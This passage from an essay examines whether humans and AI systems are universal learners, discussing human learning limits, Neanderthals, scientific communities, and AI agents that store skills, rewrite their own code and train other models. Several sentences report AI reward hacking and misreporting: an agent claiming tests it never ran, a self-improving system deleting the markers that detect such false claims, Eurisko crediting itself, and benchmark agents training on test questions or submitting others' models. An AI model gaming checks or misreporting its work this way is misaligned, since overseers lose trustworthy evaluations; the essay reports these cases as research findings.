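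If the cortex is a general learner, people can acquire a module by giving themselves suitable practice and feedback, without knowing how to build it. This makes step 2 much easier, but it limits them to modules the learning system can produce.

### Limits on what people can learn

Some limits on human learning block an ability entirely, but others block only one way of getting it. People can't picture Hall's four-dimensional objects, but they can use notation to answer many questions about these objects. A cube with sides of length 1 has 2³ = 8 corners, and its longest diagonal is √(1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 1.73. Anyone who can follow that calculation can also follow the one for the four-dimensional version, which has 2⁴ = 16 corners and a longest diagonal of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2.

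Age is a bigger obstacle. Many skills have a sensitive period, usually in childhood, when the brain learns them most easily. Reading seems to depend less on age. *Learning to read in your 30s profoundly transforms the brain*, published in Nautilus, describes a study in which Indian adults, mostly women in their thirties, reached about a first-grade reading level in six months. The project's leader, Falk Huettig, thinks adults find it much harder to learn a new language. However, Dehaene and colleagues warn that their own adult learners became only moderately fluent, so age may still limit how well adults can learn to read.

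An adult who learns a second language usually keeps a foreign accent but can still say whatever they like. Missing a first language in childhood does much more damage. Deaf people who don't encounter a full signed or spoken language until later usually never master its grammar. Because people learn so many other things through language, this can also keep them from acquiring many other abilities. Late learners face these limits partly because brains become less flexible with age, so a software mind that could restore its own flexibility might not have them.

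Hall notes that many people also get stuck in mathematics, programming, economics, art or music, while polymaths such as Leibniz and von Neumann seem able to learn anything. Deutsch attributes most failures of this kind to motivation or culture. The abacus trial suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since children in the same lessons benefited more if they started with better spatial memory, which the lessons didn't improve. But a child who can't learn the mental abacus can still add with pencil and paper. It is harder to know whether someone who gets stuck in advanced mathematics needs a different teacher, another fifty years or a different brain. If another fifty years would be enough, the limit counts against effective universality for anyone who won't live that long, but not against universality in principle.

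### Animals and Neanderthals

Hall sets out an argument against universality based on animals. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each has a limit on what it can learn, and chimpanzees will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. Humans may just have a higher limit. They learn quickly in childhood, in fairly fixed phases, and then settle into a stable understanding of the world, and no individual improves without limit.

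The adults who learned to read are evidence against the idea that understanding becomes fixed. The argument is still correct that nobody has yet observed a mind that can learn without limit. But that doesn't show such a mind is impossible, since nobody had observed a universal machine before the first computers either.

Hall's argument from human uniqueness supports the opposite conclusion. Humans and chimpanzees have nearly the same genes, yet humans live all over the planet, and when he wrote, as many humans were born every eight hours as there were chimpanzees alive. He thinks a difference this large needs a qualitative explanation, such as an unlimited ability to learn. But a small difference can have very large effects when improvements build on one another, as happens in the simple growth model when *r* goes from just below 1 to just above it. The contrast with chimpanzees therefore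 doesn't require a new kind of mental machinery.

Hall thinks the contrast with Neanderthals is even more telling. In his account, their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years, and modern humans replaced them within about 6,000 years of reaching Europe. He concludes that Neanderthals had more specialised mental organs, while modern humans had a general-purpose one. He warns that one of his main sources on Neanderthals was already out of date.

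Archaeologists now have a very different picture of Neanderthals. Around 200,000 years ago, Neanderthals made glue by heating birch bark while limiting its air supply. About 176,000 years ago, they broke up stalagmites and arranged them in large rings deep inside Bruniquel Cave in France. They later made cord by twisting plant fibres. They also had children with modern humans over thousands of years, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa inherited 1 or 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

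The history of our own species also weakens Hall's argument. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time its technology also changed slowly. In the Middle East, Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens* made such similar stone tools that archaeologists often can't tell from the tools alone who made them. If slow innovation shows that Neanderthals lacked a general-purpose mind, it shows the same about early *Homo sapiens*. Ancient DNA suggests that many Neanderthals lived in small, isolated groups, with fewer people to invent things and pass them on. That may explain much of the difference in innovation without any difference in individual minds.

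### Can a community be universal when its members aren't?

Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example of universality. Scientists forget things, get set in their ways and die, but the community keeps its records and recruits new members. It has also overcome some of people's strongest intuitions, such as the feeling that the ground is still. Hall thinks it can also escape the problem of inductive bias. Any one scientist may have the wrong assumptions for a problem, but a community can try many sets until one works. He cites Alfred Wegener, who went against geological orthodoxy by proposing that continents drift.

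A whole can do things that none of its parts can do alone. A NAND gate, a simple component of computer chips, takes two signals and outputs 0 only if both are 1, but with enough of these gates and enough memory, engineers can build a universal computer. The parts do have to be of the right kind. A chip made only of AND gates can never turn a 0 into a 1. Similarly, a million chimpanzees would not form a scientific community, because its members probably need to be able to explain ideas to one another, check them and build on them.

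A community benefits from having more members when their limits differ. Suppose each person has a one in a thousand chance of being able to solve a certain problem. If the chances are independent, a group of 10,000 has about a 99.995 per cent chance of including someone who can. If all humans share the obstacle, the group is no better off than one person. The same applies to Hall's suggestion that engineers could build a machine that emulates the scientific community. Ten thousand copies of one AI would work faster than one, but they would all start with the same limits.

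A community can also know things that no member does. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred mathematicians. Specialists understand its parts, and the community can rely on the result. This works because mathematicians could divide the proof into pieces that one person could understand. Hall's conclusion holds only if every problem can be divided this way, or if the community can build a mind that handles the ones that can't. Poetry might be a difficult case, since a thousand people who each contribute a good word won't usually produce a good poem.

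Hall also cites the exponential growth of science and technology, but that growth has needed more and more people. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A community that can keep recruiting researchers, or building them, can offset this for a long time. A community with a fixed number of members might never stop learning but take longer and longer to acquire each new ability.

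## Evidence from AI systems that write tools and train other models

A community that could build its own researchers would never run short of them. AI companies have started to do this on a small scale, with AI systems that write tools for themselves, edit their own code and train other models. But people still do important parts of this work, and the module-building argument depends on which parts they do.

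### AM and Eurisko

Researchers were trying to make programs extend themselves long before language models existed. In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb for making new concepts and estimating how interesting they were. One rule, for example, was to look at extreme cases. AM applied it to the concept of a divisor, looked at numbers with very few divisors, and found the primes. It later rediscovered the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It could not prove anything, and after a promising start it produced fewer and fewer worthwhile concepts.

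Lenat later explained why AM started well and then stalled. AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a language whose basic operations resemble those of elementary mathematics, so a small change to a program often produced another meaningful concept. Concepts further from the basics needed longer programs, and small changes to those mostly produced nonsense. AM's rules of thumb also suited sets better than numbers, and AM couldn't write new rules.

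Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could apply its rules to the rules themselves. In 1981 it helped him win a national tournament of a space war game with an odd fleet of mostly small, slow, heavily armed ships. Lenat took about 60 per cent of the credit, because he had steered the search by throwing out poor results. Eurisko was also bad at judging its own work. One of its new rules quickly received almost the highest possible rating, but Lenat found that it only added its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries.

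According to Hall, sceptics who spoke of the "bootstrap fallacy" mentioned AM and Eurisko most often, although they had come closest to the kind of learning people wanted. Most other programs either learned from experience only within an area their programmers had defined, or were more general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, reached the same limit on complexity as Eurisko.

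Hall also reports the computer scientist Lou Steinberg's suggestion about why research on programs that write programs had faded. A specification saves effort only if it is much simpler than the finished program, but understanding a simple specification takes knowledge of the world. For example, someone who asks for a program to schedule nurses' shifts won't mention that nurses need to sleep. Language models have a great deal of this knowledge, which computers in 1980 lacked, so the old failures are only weak evidence about what language models can do.

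### Agents that store skills

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the player's situation, such as making an iron pickaxe, and writes code to do it. The game returns error messages and results, and GPT-4 revises the code until another call to GPT-4 judges the task complete. Voyager then stores the program with a short description so later programs can use it.

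In 160 rounds, Voyager found 63 kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. Without the judging step, it found 73 per cent fewer. The stored skills mattered less at first, but without them Voyager levelled off in later rounds. The researchers then put it in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks. It completed all four in every trial, while earlier agents completed none. Without its stored skills, it still completed most of them but took longer. So the skills mainly made Voyager faster at tasks GPT-4 could work out anyway.

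People gave Voyager its general goal, to discover as many different things as possible, and the commands for controlling its character. GPT-4 chose the specific tasks using what it had learned from human writing, which includes a lot about Minecraft. The evaluation signal came partly from the game, which records exactly what the player owns.

Later agents do something similar on websites. In 2025 Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues had an agent turn its successful actions into small programs, such as one that searches a shop for a product. The agent kept a program only if it worked when tried again. On a benchmark of web tasks, this agent succeeded 23.5 per cent more often than the same agent without these programs, and 11.3 per cent more often than one that stored its skills as written advice.

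An untested skill seems much less useful. SkillsBench (2026) gave agents written instructions for dozens of tasks in fields such as healthcare and software. Instructions written by people raised the agents' success rate by about 16 percentage points on average. When the agents had to write their own instructions before attempting a task, they gained nothing on average. This is a problem for step 2 of the module-building argument, because the agents could use a good module but couldn't write one from what they already knew. The web agent did better after it had practised and checked the results, which is also how people acquire most of their skills.

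### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that gives the model its tools and instructions. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites this software. It tries each change and measures the result, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof that a change will help.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent. In each round it picks an agent from its collection, usually one with a good score, and shows that agent a record of its own failures. The agent proposes an improvement and edits its own code. If the new version still works, it joins the collection. After 80 rounds the best agent fixed 50 per cent of a set of faults in real software, up from 20 per cent, and its score on a second coding test rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Two simpler versions of the system did worse,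 one in which the program that made the changes stayed fixed and one in which each agent had to build on the latest one. Many of the improvements were practical, such as better tools for viewing and editing files, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

People supplied the goal and the evaluation signal, since they had chosen the faults and knew how to check each repair. They also supplied the language model, which stayed the same throughout. In a side experiment, the researchers asked for a fix to a different problem, in which an agent claimed to have run tests it hadn't run. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers the researchers used to detect the false claims. Eurisko's self-crediting rule had exploited its evaluation signal in much the same way more than forty years earlier.

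In this design, an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing its own code, so each improvement can help with the next. Getting better at poetry wouldn't help in this way. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two later systems that may help. Hyperagents puts the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes into one program that can edit both, so the method of improvement can itself improve. Self-Harness looks for an agent's weaknesses, proposes changes to the software around the model, and checks that each change hasn't broken something that used to work. That should help prevent repairs from causing new faults, at least when the system has a test for the ability that might break.

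### Agents that train other models

Training a model for a task comes closest to building a module in the sense the argument depends on. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents can do this. Each agent was given a small language model that had learned to predict text but not yet to answer questions or follow instructions. The agent had ten hours, one powerful graphics processor and internet access to improve the model's score on one of seven tests. It had to find its own data, write its own training code and decide what to try.

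With four small models and seven tests, each agent had 28 assignments. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had an overall score of 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 for the untrained models and 51.1 for the versions that the models' own makers had trained. Just showing the untrained models a few worked examples raised their score to 18.1. The overall score hides big differences between tests (all figures are percentages, averaged over the four models):

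| Test | Untrained | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Trained by the makers | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software functions | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28 |
| Coding | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9 |

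The agent closed most of the gap in using software functions, where a model only has to produce a command in exactly the right form, and the least of it in creative writing. The science result is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would score 25 per cent and the untrained models often failed only because they answered in the wrong format. In a few cases, agents' versions of a model outscored the maker's own. One agent trained a Google model to score 89 per cent on using software functions, compared with 67 for Google's own version, though Google had trained its version for many tasks rather than just this one.

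Rank and colleagues supplied the goal and the test. The data that agents found online came mostly from people or from models that people had built. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading the makers' finished model and submitting it as their own.

Agents have improved quickly at this work. A model released in September 2025 scored 9.9, and one released that November scored 17.1. By November 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had an official score of 33.8, according to Gao and colleagues, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 36.4 in their own slightly different set-up. Creative-writing scores improved too, at least for some agents. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 got SmolLM3-3B, one of the four small models, to 37.2 in creative writing, compared with 49.2 for the makers' version. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Opus 4.8 overall but reached only 13.6 in creative writing.

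Gao and colleagues found that large gains in creative writing often come from distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's answers. The agent doesn't have to know what good writing is, because the small model learns to copy one that already writes well. As in the poetry example, the agent borrows its taste, and the same limits apply.

Gao and colleagues also trained a model to be better at training models. They turned published research into 281 practice assignments, had stronger models attempt them, and kept the attempts that avoided common mistakes and produced a measurable improvement. They then trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on these attempts. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, higher than GPT-5.5's score in the same set-up. It improved the small model in 11 of the 28 assignments before this training and in 26 afterwards.

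A model can therefore learn to build modules, at least when better builders provide examples. The examples also limited what the model learned. Attempts at hard mathematics rarely led to measurable improvement, so few were selected, and the model stayed weak at training others for competition mathematics. Gao and colleagues also say they haven't used their model to train its own successor.

### Where abilities stood in late 2026

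METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete in half of its attempts. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

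The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every alternative assumption. But a consistent error in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

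Ordinary work is also messier than these tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's trend with OpenAI's data on tasks that its own staff give to AI. For tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, the projected length was 33 times what OpenAI had observed. When the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, none of them met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

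METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results bear on step 3 of the module-building argument, because a system that can't design a good test can't give itself an evaluation signal for a new ability.

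In mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, AI has gone far beyond AM. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers from early December in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model found shapes that the conjecture ruled out, which can be matched point for point with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere without tearing, but never in a way that is smooth everywhere. The proof-checking program Lean has confirmed the main result.

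### Ruthenis's claims about language models

These results let us check Ruthenis's 2023 view that training gives language models a huge stock of problem-solving modules but no way to make new ones afterwards. If someone tells a model that a made-up word stands for −1 and then uses the word in a sum, the model gets the answer right. Ruthenis explained this as filling a blank in an existing module. He thought more abstract modules have bigger blanks, such as the rules of a game or the style of an author, so a model can seem very flexible while adapting only in ways that its training prepared.

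In 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues trained a small network, similar to a language model, on random linear functions. When they showed it a few values of a new function, it predicted further values about as well as the standard statistical method. It had in effect learned a method for learning, but one suited to the kind of function it had trained on.

The claim that AI systems have "no mechanism for new modules" is now false. Voyager stores programs it didn't start with, and agents on PostTrainBench produce trained models with abilities that the original models lacked. The claim may still be true of the language model inside such a system. Its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it works out in one conversation is lost unless something outside it keeps a record. Ruthenis could reply that writing a Minecraft program or a training script only fills in more blanks.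 To test that, researchers would need a complete list of the modules a model already has, and nobody has one.

He also said that the models' ideas were only variations on the known, that they were less creative than an average person, and that they had produced no scientific breakthroughs. The claim about breakthroughs was fair in 2023, but the proofs of late 2026 have made it outdated. In mathematics, at least, it's also hard to call the average person more creative than a system that solves problems generations of mathematicians couldn't. Whether the proofs are variations on the known depends on how broadly that phrase is defined. Most new proofs, including those by people, combine existing techniques in a new way. If that counts as variation, almost everyone's ideas are only variations on the known.

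Ruthenis said he would be convinced if a model invented a new field of science. Proving an old conjecture doesn't require this, because mathematicians had already decided it was worth proving. The claim that a model can't pursue a direction nobody has already identified therefore remains untested, though the useless evaluations that models designed for METR are mild evidence for it.

He also predicted that making language models bigger wouldn't produce general intelligence. Besides changing the size of models, developers have since trained them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, let them reason at length before replying, and given them tools. The success of these systems doesn't show what a larger version of a 2023 model would have done, so this prediction is untested too.

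### One ability or many

If AI systems had a single general ability, improving it might make them capable in every field at once. Researchers can look for such an ability by giving models a battery of tests, as psychologists do with people to calculate *g*. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, did this with 1,232 models and found that one factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in their scores, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent in humans. Epoch AI compared how 17 tests rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different ones, so a model's performance on one kind of task is a good guide to its performance on another.

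In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that this general factor has been breaking up. He collected published scores for 39 models on 14 tests, but fewer than half of the possible scores were available, so his best-known comparison uses only a small part of the data. For eight models from 2023 and early 2024, one factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variance on four tests. For four models from late 2024 onwards, it accounted for 64 per cent. He links the fall to the arrival of models that specialise in reasoning.

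Four models are too few to show this. If four models had completely unrelated scores on four tests, the largest factor would still account for about 60 per cent of the variance on average, because some pattern will nearly always appear to fit so few models. With eight models it would account for a little under half, so the 92 per cent is clearly more than chance. Krakauer says that his data can't confirm a second factor. When he adds the models one at a time and recalculates, the first factor's share never falls below 90 per cent.

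A more convincing reason for caution is that newer models are better at nearly everything, which makes all the scores rise together. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, one factor still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance on five tests, down from 90, so the general factor is strong even among models of about the same age. But as with Pinker's car ratings, one mechanism needn't produce all the abilities. Companies with more money and better engineers can improve many separate mechanisms at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls these two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". It also describes a second, weaker factor that separates Anthropic's Claude models from the others and seems to match Anthropic's priorities.

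Han and colleagues found separate groups of neurons inside language models for language and for three kinds of reasoning. In GPT-2, an early model that could do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones, they found only a broad division between language and everything else. The finer divisions therefore seem to appear when a model learns to do the tasks, and aren't just a result of the tasks using different words. The separation is clearest for language. Disabling the neurons for one language task cut accuracy by 20 percentage points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on non-language tasks.

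A strong general factor can exist alongside separate modules, because training on more and better data improves all of them. This supports Ruthenis on one point, since training built these modules, without the models identifying a gap and designing something to fill it.

### Uneven abilities and training effort

Models are still much better at some things than others, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's idea of strange intelligence would predict. This unevenness would count against universality if the weaknesses persisted however hard people tried to fix them, but most of the evidence suggests that people have tried harder to improve some abilities than others. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up in programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted. Different companies' models also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*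 reports that OpenAI's model scored 170 on an index of mathematical ability and 164 on one for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. In the experiments on literary style, cheap extra training fixed a weakness that instructions couldn't.

However, companies concentrate on programming and mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers, which makes training by trial and error easy. A model's weakness in judging philosophical arguments could come from a lack of effort or from the lack of a good evaluation signal. Anyone who cares enough can supply the effort, but without a good signal, more effort may just produce a model that scores better on a flawed evaluation.

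*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that benchmarks meant to measure intelligence poorly predict which models people prefer and which do better at real tasks. Some of the unevenness may therefore come from the choice of tests.

Even if training effort explains all of the unevenness in models' abilities, people decided where that effort went. A system that built its own modules would find its weak spots and work on them without a company first deciding that they mattered. Models' strengths follow their makers' priorities, which suggests that models aren't doing much of this yet, but doesn't show that they couldn't.

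### Signs of a threshold

A threshold would be easiest to recognise in a closed loop, where a system trains a successor that is better at training, and the process continues without new ideas, data or tests from people. In the simple growth model, *r* would then be at least 1 for the machine alone. None of the experiments above comes close to showing this. Gao and colleagues stopped after one step, and the Darwin Gödel Machine never changed its language model.

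The closest thing to such a loop is inside the AI companies. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, it found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress. A doubling doesn't by itself put *r* above 1, because a loop can give a large boost and still fade. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into stages: more capable AI does more research work, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. The question is whether this loop can sustain itself without more computing power.

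Suppose a 10 per cent gain in capability leads to 20 per cent more research work. If experiments have to wait for computers, that might raise total effort by only 8 per cent, which might then produce a further 6 per cent gain. If this pattern continues, each gain is 0.6 times the one before, and the gains add up to 25 per cent. If experiments waited less and effort rose by 16 per cent, the next gain would be 12 per cent and progress would accelerate. Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power cancels any extra research work, but that the shortage could still become serious later. He now considers runaway progress moderately more likely than before, but far from certain.

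Outsiders can't settle this with the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation. METR's published time horizons have been growing at a fairly steady rate. Growth in computing power and the number of researchers could explain this without a threshold, but the trend doesn't rule one out, because systems with *r* just below and just above 1 look much the same for several rounds.

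Even a closed loop in software might never produce a module for poetry. Stronger evidence for universality would come from a system that found an ability it lacked in a field with no ready-made test, devised its own way to judge success, and built a module that independent experts also thought was good. It would then have to repeat this in unrelated fields, without people choosing the fields or supplying the standards. No published experiment appears to have shown this in even one field.
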